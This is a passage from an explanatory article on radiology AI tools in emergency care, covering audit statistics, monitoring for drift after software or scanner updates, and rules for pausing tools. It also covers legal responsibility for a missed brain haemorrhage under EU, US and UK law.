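| Negative predictive value | True negatives ÷ all unflagged | 1,892 ÷ 1,898 = 99.7% | 1,882 ÷ 1,898 = 99.2% |
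| Enhanced detection rate | Extra cases ÷ all cases | 6 ÷ 60 = 10% | 6 ÷ 70 = 8.6% |

Sensitivity suffers most. The radiologist's own sensitivity falls from 90% to 77% as well, so the audit flatters both readers.

If mistakes by people and software were unrelated, the expected number of pneumothoraces missed by both would be 6 × 6 ÷ 48, or less than one. But faint pneumothoraces are hard for both to detect, so a department should not rely on this estimate.

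To find shared misses, someone has to reread X-rays that both the AI and the human reader called normal. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* proposes that radiologists report a random selection of the X-rays an autonomous tool has cleared. The same approach works here, but it takes a lot of reading. With ten shared misses among 1,892 agreed negatives, a random sample of 200 has a one in three chance of containing none. The department would have to reread about 500 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

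A cheaper method is to check the AI's results against later evidence, such as a chest CT taken within the next few days. The Royal College would ideally judge the AI against pathology results or the patient's final outcome, with reports and follow-up imaging as alternatives. Patients who have a CT are likely to be sicker than the rest, so their results would not give the overall rate of missed cases. These results could still quickly reveal a serious problem.

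The comparison becomes less reliable once the tool is live. Suppose radiologists now accept all 54 correct flags, but the absence of a flag reassures them and they overlook three of the six pneumothoraces that only they would have found before. They report 57 cases instead of 54, so care has improved overall. But the AI's measured sensitivity is now 54 ÷ 57, or 95%, although the software has not improved. The three newly missed cases do not appear as mismatches because neither the radiologists nor the AI reported them. A department should therefore keep its shadow-mode results as the baseline and be suspicious of any later improvement in agreement.

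### Telling a change from chance

The Royal College gives the example of disagreement between the AI and radiologists over pneumothorax rising from 3% to 8% between two audits. The department could then review the affected cases and monitor the tool more closely until it finds the cause. The example does not include the number of X-rays, and a rise based on only a few could be due to chance.

| X-rays in each audit | 95% interval for 3% | 95% interval for 8% | 95% interval for the rise | Chance of detecting a real rise this large |
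|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0–8.5% | 4.1–15.0% | −1.7 to 12.3 points | About 34% |
| 200 | 1.4–6.4% | 5.0–12.6% | 0.5 to 9.9 points | About 59% |
| 500 | 1.8–4.9% | 5.9–10.7% | 2.2 to 8.0 points | About 94% |

With 100 X-rays in each audit, the rise in disagreements from 3% to 8% could be chance. With 200, the same rise is just distinguishable from chance, but a department would still miss a real change of this size about four times in ten. Each audit needs about 325 X-rays to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

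A busy emergency department might take 325 chest X-rays in a week or two. But the Royal College refers to disagreement "for pneumothorax cases", which could mean only X-rays that show or might show a pneumothorax. If a department confirms 60 such cases in each audit, collecting 325 would take more than five audits. Departments need to decide which X-rays to count before they compare audits.

Waiting for certainty before investigating would be a mistake, though. Reviewing eight mismatched X-rays takes less than an hour, and if six of them come from the same new scanner, the department has good reason to check that scanner, even if the change in the tool's performance isn't statistically significant. The table is more useful as a warning that a small audit that finds no change is weak evidence that the tool is still working.

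Departments can also monitor results continuously. Luis and colleagues used cumulative sum charts, which add up each scan's small deviation from the expected result. Chance deviations tend to cancel out, but a lasting change moves the total steadily in one direction until it crosses a limit. Their charts tracked how often each tool reported each finding, adjusted for patients' age and sex, so they could be used without knowing the correct diagnoses.

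These charts also raise false alarms. Luis and colleagues set each limit to give about a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing had changed, so a department running 40 charts would expect two false alarms. At the trust with usable data, they saw four signals across the two tools and acknowledge that some may be due to chance.

### Drift after updates

Drift is a change in a tool's performance over time as patients, scanners or software change. The clearest example comes from breast screening, outside emergency imaging. The Royal College, citing a 2023 study, describes how a routine software upgrade to a mammography system tripled the share of examinations that an AI tool flagged for recall, to nearly 50%. The AI tool had not changed, but it was sensitive to image contrast and processing, and the upgrade had altered both. Staff set a new threshold for the new software version, and the recall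 rate returned to an acceptable level.

A change this large is easy to detect. In 50 examinations, the department would expect about eight recalls but see nearly 25. Smaller effects are harder to notice and can be good or bad. *The impact of updated imaging software*, another breast imaging study, tested several models on images from before and after an update. Two models did better on the newer images and one did worse.

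Updating the AI can also change its results. In another of the Royal College's examples, a hospital ran two versions of a lung nodule tool on the same chest CTs. The versions counted different numbers of nodules in 80% of cases, and in about 20% of patients, the measured sizes differed enough to change the follow-up. This doesn't show which version was right, but if the tool is updated between a patient's scans, a nodule could seem to have grown when only the software had changed.

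Evidence from emergency imaging is more limited. Venugopal and colleagues describe a triage tool that staff paused after a scanner update. This is close to what a department would want to see, but the example may be hypothetical. Tombach and colleagues give firmer numbers on what a new version can do, having run two prototypes of a Siemens Healthineers haemorrhage tool on the same 996 head CTs.

| Result on 996 head CTs | Earlier version | Later version |
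|---|---|---|
| Haemorrhages found, out of 103 | 80 | 91 |
| False alarms | 22 | 44 |
| Share of flags that were correct | 78% | 67% |
| Scans on which the tool was wrong | 4.5% | 5.6% |

The later version found 11 more haemorrhages but raised 22 more false alarms, a trade-off most emergency departments would accept. A department that tracked only the share of flags that were correct, or how often the tool disagreed with radiologists, would conclude that the update had made the tool worse. Because disagreement rates give false alarms and missed haemorrhages equal weight, departments should count the two separately, especially after an update.

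At the Mayo Clinic, a tool that outlines the arteries of the head and neck frequently failed on images from new photon-counting CT scanners, which often produce larger images and thinner slices. Specialists then had to draw the outlines from scratch, and the median turnaround rose from 19 to 44 minutes. Each failure looked different when staff reported it, and they found the pattern only when they examined a year of failures together. Cook's team then stopped sending the largest images to the tool and began developing a new model.

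These examples suggest retesting a tool whenever the scanner, the image-processing software or the AI changes, without waiting for the next scheduled audit. Brady and colleagues proposed in 2024 that hospitals record the characteristics of their images when they accept a tool and retest it if those characteristics later change. A department could store about 200 scans with known diagnoses and run each new version of the AI on them before releasing it. However, stored scans can't reveal the effect of a new scanner, because they come from the old one.

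### Assess-AI and the cost of monitoring

It is unclear how many hospitals monitor their AI tools. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* describes radiology tools as "commonly unmonitored" once they are in use, and Luis and colleagues write that monitoring often depends on informal feedback, occasional audits and incident reports. Neither source gives a count. The Mayo Clinic created its AI team in 2019 but began systematic monitoring only in spring 2024. Before then, radiologists often had to tell the team when results were missing. Many smaller institutions have probably not started systematic monitoring, given that a large, wealthy one took five years.

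The American College of Radiology runs a registry called Assess-AI that helps hospitals monitor their AI tools. Hospitals send it AI results, radiology reports with patients' identities removed, basic patient characteristics and technical details of the scans. The registry uses a language model to identify whether each report mentions a finding the radiologist made, such as an intracranial haemorrhage, and compares this with the AI's result. It then shows each hospital its agreement rate alongside the rates for similar hospitals and the country as a whole. According to the American College of Radiology (2026), the registry covers several emergency findings, including haemorrhage, pulmonary embolism, pneumothorax, large vessel occlusion and fractures of the neck.

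Staff can open mismatched cases in a local program that shows the images, the report and the AI output together. Coombs, Cook and Nierengarten (2026), in *ARCH‑AI + Assess‑AI*, recommend reviewing agreement monthly and setting thresholds that trigger an investigation. They also suggest filtering results by scanner and software version, which should help staff trace a fall in agreement to an upgrade. Two of the three work for the College, and their article does not give the number of participating hospitals.

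The registry treats the radiologist's report as the truth, so when the radiologist and the imaging tool miss the same finding, it counts as agreement, just as in the pneumothorax audit. The College acknowledges that language models can also make mistakes, and calls their answers "surrogate ground truth". A steady rate of misread reports does little harm when a hospital is watching for changes. But if the College switched to a language model that interpreted "possible haemorrhage" differently, agreement could shift at every hospital without any change in the imaging tools.

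The American College of Radiology's *Assess-AI FAQs* lists fees from $1,500 for practices with up to five radiologists and five imaging locations to $12,500 for those with more than 55 of each, plus a one-time $500 registration fee for practices new to the College's registries. Staff time probably costs more than these fees. If a radiologist's reading is worth $10 per X-ray, as the Agarwal experiment assumed, rereading 500 agreed negatives costs $5,000, more than three times the lowest fee.

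Small departments also learn less from each audit, because fewer scans give wider confidence intervals. Pooling results across hospitals helps detect problems in the AI itself, since a faulty new version should lower agreement at every hospital that installs it. It helps much less with a problem caused by one hospital's scanner. A small department could start with a daily count of analysed scans, a retest after every update and a review of mismatches, and leave large random samples to a regional network. The Royal College acknowledges that many digital tools for large-scale monitoring are not available in every NHS trust, and accepts targeted manual review where they are missing.

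Departments also need to keep the results. At one trust in Luis and colleagues' study, the monitoring platform deleted its raw data after 30 days, before the researchers had extracted them. If a hospital with a similar platform discovered a missed bleed six weeks later, it might have no record of what the AI had shown.

### Pausing and withdrawing a tool

In its announcement of the parameter, the American College of Radiology lists "stop rules" among the things practices should define. The parameter itself makes the governance group responsible for withdrawing tools but contains no rules for when to do so.

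Writing a good stop rule is difficult because a sensitive rule will often stop a tool that is working. Suppose the hospital with 20 head CTs a night and 10% prevalence pauses its haemorrhage tool whenever it flags more than twice the usual number of scans in a night. The usual number is 2.7, so six flags would trigger the rule. A tool that had not changed would reach six about once every three weeks. Applying the rule to weekly totals instead would almost never stop a working tool, but a fault could last up to a week. A reasonable compromise is to check the flagged scans quickly when there are six in a night, and to pause the tool only if most of the flags are wrong for the same reason, such as blurred images from one scanner.

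Somebody on duty must also have the authority to pause the tool, because a governance group that meets monthly can't do so overnight. The group can authorize the night radiologist in advance and specify whom the radiologist should inform.

When a hospital pauses an AI tool, radiographers and emergency doctors who have come to expect its flags need to know that none will appear, or they may take the absence of a flag as reassurance. If the tool normally reorders the queue, someone has to watch for urgent scans again.

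Stogiannos and colleagues list inaccurate results, complicated workflows and high maintenance costs among the reasons for permanently withdrawing a tool. The hospital then has to deal safely with any patient data stored in the tool and close the connection through which the vendor received new data. The Mayo Clinic retired a tool for outlining the prostate after a change to the clinic's computer systems stopped images from reaching the tool. Staff did not repair the connection because they found that another model already did the same job.

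## Legal and ethical responsibility

Even a well-tested tool will miss some haemorrhages, and so will the people who check it. Suppose the woman who fell has a thin bleed, the radiologist reports a normal brain, and the emergency doctor sends her home still taking her blood thinner. She returns the next day with a large haemorrhage and never fully recovers. The radiologist, the emergency doctor, the hospital and the company that made the AI tool might all be held responsible for the harm.

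### One missed haemorrhage, two versions

In both versions of the case, the radiologist missed the bleed and the woman suffered the same injury. In the first, the AI tool wrongly left the scan unflagged, which reassured the radiologist, who then overlooked the bleed. In the second, the tool correctly outlined the bleed, but the radiologist took it for a calcification and overruled the tool.

An injured patient could bring two main kinds of claim. For negligence, the patient has to show that a doctor or hospital gave care below the standard of a reasonably competent professional, and that better care would probably have prevented the injury. For product liability, the patient has to show that the AI tool was defective and that the defect caused the injury.

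| Party | AI missed the bleed and the radiologist followed it | AI flagged the bleed and the radiologist overruled it |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | Can argue that a competent colleague might also have missed a faint bleed | Also has to explain why the mark did not prompt a closer look |
| Emergency doctor | Exposed if the woman's condition clearly contradicted the report | More exposed if the doctor saw the flag and did not phone the radiologist |
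| Hospital | May answer for its staff's mistakes, and for poor testing, training or staffing | The same, and for a display that made correct flags easy to dismiss |
| Manufacturer | Exposed if the miss came from a defect | Hard to blame, because the tool worked |

A single miss is poor evidence of a defect. A tool with 90% sensitivity misses one bleed in ten even when it works as described. The woman would have a better case if the tool's real sensitivity was far below the stated figure, or if the manufacturer knew that it failed on motion-blurred scans and did not warn hospitals. Her own scan cannot show either, so she needs results from many patients, which only the hospital and the manufacturer are likely to have.

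How easily the patient can prove causation also depends on what she says should have happened. If she argues that a sound tool would have flagged the bleed, the link to her injury is strong, because radiologists accept most correct flags. But to argue that the hospital should never have shown the radiologist the tool's result, she has to show that the radiologist would probably have found the bleed unaided.

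In an earlier example, the tool's failure to flag a bleed lowered the radiologist's chance of finding it from 60% to 50%. Of every 100 such bleeds, the radiologist would miss 50 with the tool and 40 without it, so the tool would account for only ten of the 50 misses. A court that asks what was more likely than not would probably reject her argument. In the mammography experiment with eye tracking, sensitivity for cancers that the AI missed fell from 71% to 39%. By the same reasoning, the AI would account for 32 of 61 misses, or just over half.

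### The EU AI Act and its dates

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, treats an AI tool as high-risk if it is a medical device that an outside body must assess before sale. According to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*, this covers the vast majority of AI medical devices, including diagnostic imaging software. Industry groups had lobbied for medical devices to follow only the existing device rules, but lawmakers kept both sets of rules.

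The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed the high-risk rules for medical devices by a year.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Hospitals and manufacturers have a duty concerning their staff's knowledge of AI, which the amendment has since softened |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the European Commission to specify where device rules already give equal protection, so that some AI Act requirements can be limited |
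| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules, including Articles 14 and 26, apply to AI medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities |

Some guidance for hospitals is out of date. Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026) tell healthcare facilities to be ready by August 2026, but their article, *The EU AI Act*, was published a few weeks before the amendment.

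A tool already on the market in August 2028 is exempt from the high-risk rules unless its design changes significantly after that date. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that this exemption applies to a whole model, so a manufacturer can keep selling new copies of an unchanged product. A private hospital could therefore use an old haemorrhage tool well into the 2030s without these rules applying. The exemption also gives manufacturers a reason to avoid major improvements. Tools used in public hospitals will probably have to comply by the 2030 deadline, if those hospitals count as public authorities.

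### What manufacturers and hospitals have to do

Article 14 is mainly about design. As the European Commission's *Article 14* sets out, a manufacturer must build a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. It can build safeguards into the product, identify measures for the hospital to take, or do both. The people who oversee the tool must be able to:

- understand its abilities and limits, and notice when it behaves abnormally
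- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- interrupt the system safely.

The manufacturer of a haemorrhage tool might meet these requirements with a display that distinguishes a rejected scan from a negative one, a button that hides the output, and figures showing which kinds of bleed the tool tends to miss.

The requirement on automation bias offers less protection than it appears to, because wrong suggestions can sway even physicians trained in AI. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) find that the Act divides responsibility for automation bias unevenly between manufacturers and the organisations that use their tools, and that authorities will struggle to enforce a duty to make people aware of the bias. Article 14 requires two competent people to confirm a match from some biometric identification systems before anyone acts on it,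 but it has no such rule for diagnosis.

The effect of human oversight requirements will depend heavily on how authorities check compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of methods, from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist could confirm that the manual for a haemorrhage detection tool mentions automation bias. An experiment could measure how often radiologists find bleeds that the tool has missed, which is what matters to patients.

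Article 26 covers the hospital, which the Act calls a deployer. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems* reproduces the hospital's two central duties, which are to use the tool according to its instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires the hospital to inform affected staff and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. Other paragraphs require it to monitor the tool, report serious incidents and keep the logs for at least six months. The monitoring platform that deleted its raw data after 30 days might not meet the six-month requirement.

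"Authority" and "support" may be the most useful words in Article 26 for a radiologist working alone at night. A hospital has arguably not assigned oversight as the Act requires if it leaves a trainee with 20 unread scans, no power to pause the tool and nobody to phone. No court has yet had reason to decide this, because the duty does not apply to medical devices until 2028.

The duty already in force is less demanding. Since the amendment, hospitals have to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but they do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. A hospital that met only this duty could have an untrained doctor review the tool's output.

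Breaking the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Dennstädt and colleagues. The fine does not compensate an injured patient, though evidence of a breach could strengthen the patient's negligence claim. The same article cites an EU survey in which only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for the Act.

The rules could still change before 2028. The Commission's power to limit overlapping requirements covers Article 14 but not Article 26, so manufacturers may get relief that hospitals do not. A separate proposal from December 2025 would make the device rules the main framework for AI medical devices. The European Parliament aims to vote on its position in early 2027, according to the Council of the EU.

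### Who should oversee which tool

The European Society of Radiology wants regulations to define which profession oversees each AI application. *Guiding AI in radiology* (Kotter, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues, 2025) sets out the society's recommendations. The general principle is that the overseer should be trained in the task that the AI performs.

| Kind of tool | The Society's position |
|---|---|
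| Image acquisition, processing and interpretation | May require oversight by a radiologist |
| Triage of scans | High-risk, because it can influence decisions and put some groups of patients behind others |
| Improving the wording of reports | May fall outside the high-risk category, but errors can change a report's meaning |
| Workflow tools, such as automatic image layouts | Might not be high-risk, because a person checks before any important clinical decision |

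The Society accepts "similarly trained domain experts in imaging" as well as radiologists. This could include UK radiographers who write formal X-ray reports. Like the American College of Radiology's definition of a qualified end-user, however, it would probably exclude many of the first readers in emergency departments. As a society of radiologists, it has an interest in reserving this work for its own profession. Its principle is still sensible for head CTs, but less convincing for wrist X-rays that a radiologist will read later anyway.

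Kotter and colleagues also recommend regular training and recertification of radiologists, with or without AI, to prevent deskilling. They call for research on mental load to determine how much work a person can safely oversee, and for measures of the quality of oversight. A workload limit based on this research could protect patients more than a job title does, because a qualified radiologist with too many scans may miss the same bleed as a trainee.

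They also asked the Commission to clarify how the Act treats software that reorders scans. Besides medical devices, the Act lists certain uses as high-risk, including emergency patient triage. The Commission responded in part with its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). Under this draft, emergency triage tools that are medical devices must comply with both the device rules and the AI Act, according to Osborne Clarke's *European Commission offers draft guidance on risk classification for medtech* (2026). It matters whether moving a scan up a radiologist's queue counts as triaging a patient, because the rules for listed uses apply earlier, from 2 December 2027, and give patients more rights to information.

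### Claims against manufacturers in the European Union

The AI Act does not itself provide compensation for the injured woman, so she would rely on national negligence law and the EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853). Member states must apply the directive to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Older products remain under the 1985 rules.

The new directive treats software, including AI, as a product. The woman doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, but she still has to prove a defect, an injury and a causal link. Several provisions make this easier:

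- A court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence once she has presented a plausible case. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of injury. From August 2028, a failure to meet Article 14 might count.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link that she has shown to be likely.
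- A manufacturer that controls software updates can be liable for a defect that an update introduces, or for failing to supply an update needed for safety.

The directive also bars a manufacturer from paying a patient less because someone else contributed to the injury. If a defect made the tool miss the bleed and the radiologist then overlooked it too, the woman can still claim the full amount from the manufacturer, which may then seek a share from the hospital under national law. The directive gives her little help if the tool was right and the radiologist overruled it.

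The Commission also proposed a directive on fault-based claims involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025. Claims against the radiologist and the hospital therefore still depend on each country's own law.

### Rules in the United States

The FDA treats software that analyses medical images as a medical device. In January 2026, it relaxed its policy on some software that supports clinical decisions, but image analysis software is still not exempt. Under its rules for triage software, the tool works alongside standard care, which remains the default for every scan, and must not remove scans from the queue. If the tool fails to flag a patient's bleed, its manufacturer can therefore argue that the radiologist should have read the scan as carefully as any other.

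A manufacturer can ask the FDA to authorise a plan for future changes to a tool, and then make those changes without a new submission for each. This makes it easier to correct a weakness quickly, but a hospital may receive an altered tool more often. For generative AI, which most drafting tools use, the American College of Radiology has urged the FDA to match its oversight to the level of risk.

The FDA regulates the device but not the practice of medicine, so it does not decide who must check a result, though some states have begun to do so.

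| State | Rule | Effect on a head CT |
|---|---|---|
| Texas, from September 2025 | Practitioners who use AI for diagnosis must review the records it creates and tell patients about its use | A radiologist must review an AI draft |
| Texas, from January 2026 | Providers must disclose AI used in care by the date of treatment, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency | The hospital may tell the drowsy woman later |
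| California, from January 2025 | Patient messages about clinical information that generative AI has written must carry a notice, unless a licensed provider has reviewed them | A draft that a radiologist has reviewed needs no notice |

The College also reports that Pennsylvania's House of Representatives has passed a bill on AI in patient care that emphasises transparency and physician oversight, though passage by one chamber does not make it law.

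Malpractice remains mostly a matter of state negligence law. Courts compare the radiologist with a reasonably competent colleague, usually with the help of expert witnesses. A radiologist is not automatically negligent for following or overruling the AI. As more departments use AI tools that detect haemorrhage, experts may begin to testify that a competent radiologist would have looked again at a flagged scan, or even that a competent hospital would have had such a tool.

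The woman could also sue the manufacturer. 510(k) clearance does not generally protect a manufacturer from state-law claims, as the US Supreme Court ruled in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996). But courts have often been reluctant to treat software as a product, and in many states a manufacturer meets its duty to warn by warning the doctor instead of the patient. Contracts can also move the cost back to the hospital. *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Mello and Guha, 2024) advises hospitals to watch for terms that protect the vendor and bargain for better ones.

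### How mock jurors judge the radiologist

Few AI cases have reached a US jury, so the best evidence comes from experiments. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked US adults to judge a written case in which a patient sued a radiologist for missing either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. They randomly varied what the AI had found.

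| AI result in the case | Sided with the patient, brain bleed | Sided with the patient, lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI used | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI found it and the radiologist did not | 72.9% | 78.7% |

Overruling a correct AI clearly made the radiologist look worse. It is unclear whether agreeing with a wrong AI protected the radiologist, because the differences between the first two rows could be due to chance.

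Knowing the AI's error rates also affected participants' judgments. When the AI had missed the bleed, the share siding with the patient fell from 50.0% to 34.0% if participants learned that only 1% of the AI's negative results were wrong. Participants were also more lenient towards a radiologist who had overruled a correct flag for a bleed if they knew that half of the AI's positive results were false. A department that records these rates for its own patients could therefore help its radiologists in court as well as in reading scans.

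The jurors were not unreasonable, because a flag shows the radiologist where to look, so missing a flagged bleed may be more careless than missing an unflagged one. But jurors know that the patient had a bleed, which the radiologist did not know when reading the scan. At the hospital with 2% prevalence, a radiologist who followed every flag to be legally safe would report 49 false haemorrhages for every 18 real ones, and some patients might stop taking a blood thinner unnecessarily. Two radiologists in the aneurysm study had already described this legal pressure.

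Bernstein's team later tested whether the order of reading matters, using a case in which the AI correctly flagged a brain bleed that the radiologist then missed. About 75% of participants sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after the AI, compared with about 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the AI's result. However, the veterinary experiment found that people who commit to an answer before seeing the AI's rarely change it. A workflow that protects the radiologist in court may therefore help the patient less than jurors assume.

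These experiments measure first reactions to a short text. Real jurors hear experts from both sides and deliberate, and most malpractice claims never reach them. Jurors probably do judge overruling the AI differently from agreeing with it, but the size of that difference in court is unknown.

### The position in the United Kingdom

In Great Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates imaging AI under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002 rather than the AI Act. Since June 2025, manufacturers have had to monitor devices on the market more actively and report serious incidents sooner. These duties would apply if a defect in a haemorrhage tool contributed to the woman's injury.

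In September 2025, the MHRA set up a National Commission on the Regulation of AI in Healthcare to advise it on new rules, with recommendations planned for 2026. In its call for evidence, the commission asked how to divide responsibility between manufacturers, healthcare organisations and professionals, so the regulator regards this as unsettled.

The General Medical Council, which regulates UK doctors, currently holds them responsible for the decisions they take when using AI. If a patient sued over NHS care, the trust would normally defend the claim and the NHS would pay, but the radiologist could still face a professional investigation. A claim against the manufacturer is less certain than in the EU, because the Consumer Protection Act 1987 predates modern software and does not clearly cover software sold by itself.

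### Whether responsibility should stay with a human expert

There are good ethical reasons to hold a human expert responsible. A patient harmed by an error is owed an explanation, and someone has to be able to give it, apologise and change how they work, which software cannot do. A radiologist who has to answer for a report also has a personal reason to read the scan carefully. And if each party could blame the software, perhaps nobody would accept responsibility.

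Chupetlovska, Georganta and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 radiologists at two hospitals, in Amsterdam and Zurich, for *From resistance to reliance*. Fifteen stressed the need for human oversight. On liability for AI-related errors, nine were willing to take full responsibility, four were uncertain, and four thought developers should be held responsible, particularly when AI works without supervision.

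The sample was small, and all 18 participants had used AI before. People who volunteer to discuss AI may also feel more in control of it than their colleagues. But half of this relatively confident group did not say they would accept full responsibility, which makes it hard to claim that the profession has agreed to accept it.

The main objection to holding the radiologist solely responsible is that blame is fair only if a person could have prevented the error, and a radiologist does not control all the conditions for effective oversight. The hospital decides how many scans one person reads at night, and the manufacturer decides what the screen shows. If 20 scans are waiting and each takes ten minutes to read, the last patient waits more than three hours unless the radiologist hurries. If the radiologist hurries and misses a bleed, blaming only the radiologist protects those who created the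 conditions for the error.

Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares the human nearest to an automated system to the crumple zone of a car. A crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and the human can similarly absorb the blame when the system fails. Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) make a related argument about doctors in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*.

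Chupetlovska and colleagues point out that heavy workloads make AI most attractive but also make careful oversight hardest. A hospital may buy a tool because it has too few radiologists, and then rely on those same radiologists to catch the tool's mistakes.

Radiologists worked under time pressure and answered for their reports long before AI, but AI can change the conditions of that work. If a hospital expects a radiologist to read 30 scans in the time that 20 used to take because the software helps, it weakens the human review on which its safety argument depends.

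A radiologist can be accountable for an error without having to pay for it or take all the blame. The radiologist may owe the patient an honest account of the reading, while the hospital and the manufacturer bear costs in proportion to what they controlled. Kotter and colleagues observe that the AI Act focuses on medical staff and gives less prominence to industrial and public responsibility. They also argue that a tool's users should not be solely responsible for monitoring it.

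There are several ways to share responsibility.

- **By contract.** The hospital and the manufacturer agree in advance who pays for which errors. Large hospital groups can bargain for this, but a small hospital may have to accept the vendor's terms.
- **Through the hospital.** The patient claims from the hospital, which then recovers money from the manufacturer if the tool was at fault. She does not have to work out whose mistake it was, and the hospital has a reason to staff its nights properly.
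- **Without proving fault.** In Denmark, a patient can receive compensation if an experienced specialist would have avoided the injury, without showing that a particular person was to blame. This is quicker for patients, but it needs separate ways to make hospitals and manufacturers correct their mistakes.

Shared responsibility can be unequal. If the tool missed a faint bleed and a lone radiologist had three minutes to read the scan, most of the responsibility arguably lies with the hospital. If the tool outlined the bleed clearly and a well-rested radiologist dismissed it without opening the images, most of it lies with the radiologist. In both cases, investigators need the staffing record and the time stamps as well as the scan.

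### What patients should be told

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires hospitals to inform patients when AI is used in decisions about them, but only for the high-risk uses the Act lists. It does not cover tools that are high-risk solely because they are medical devices. The duty is therefore narrower than the one Kotter and colleagues describe, which applies to any use of high-risk AI. The woman has a clear right to be informed under Article 26 only if the haemorrhage tool counts as emergency patient triage. National law on consent may require more.

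In the UK, no specific law requires doctors to tell patients about the use of AI. However, the Supreme Court ruled in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015) that doctors must tell patients about material risks, meaning those that a reasonable person in the patient's position would consider significant. A tool that only supports a full reading by a radiologist might not meet that test, but software that clears an X-ray without a radiologist probably would.

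Radiologists disagree about whether to tell patients that AI is used. Ten of the 18 interviewed thought patients should be informed and able to consent, and some suggested letting them opt in or out. Five saw no need to tell patients if a radiologist reviews the result, and compared AI with other image processing that patients never hear about. Kotter and colleagues leave open whether AI needs separate consent, but favour a simple process.

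Individual consent works badly for triage AI in an emergency. A patient may be drowsy and need a scan at once. Even if she could refuse the software, other patients' flagged scans would still move ahead of hers. A notice in the waiting area and a sentence in the radiology report, stating that software helps set the reading order and that a radiologist reads every scan, would be more realistic. If software reports some images without a radiologist, patients should know before they go home, because they may then be more willing to return if they get worse.

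After an error, the patient needs a specific account of what happened, not only a general notice. In England, hospitals have a legal duty of candour, which requires them to tell patients about incidents that cause significant harm and to apologise. For a missed brain haemorrhage, an honest account would include whether the AI tool flagged the scan, whether the radiologist saw the flag, and why the report described the brain as normal. The hospital can give that account only if it has kept the AI's original output.
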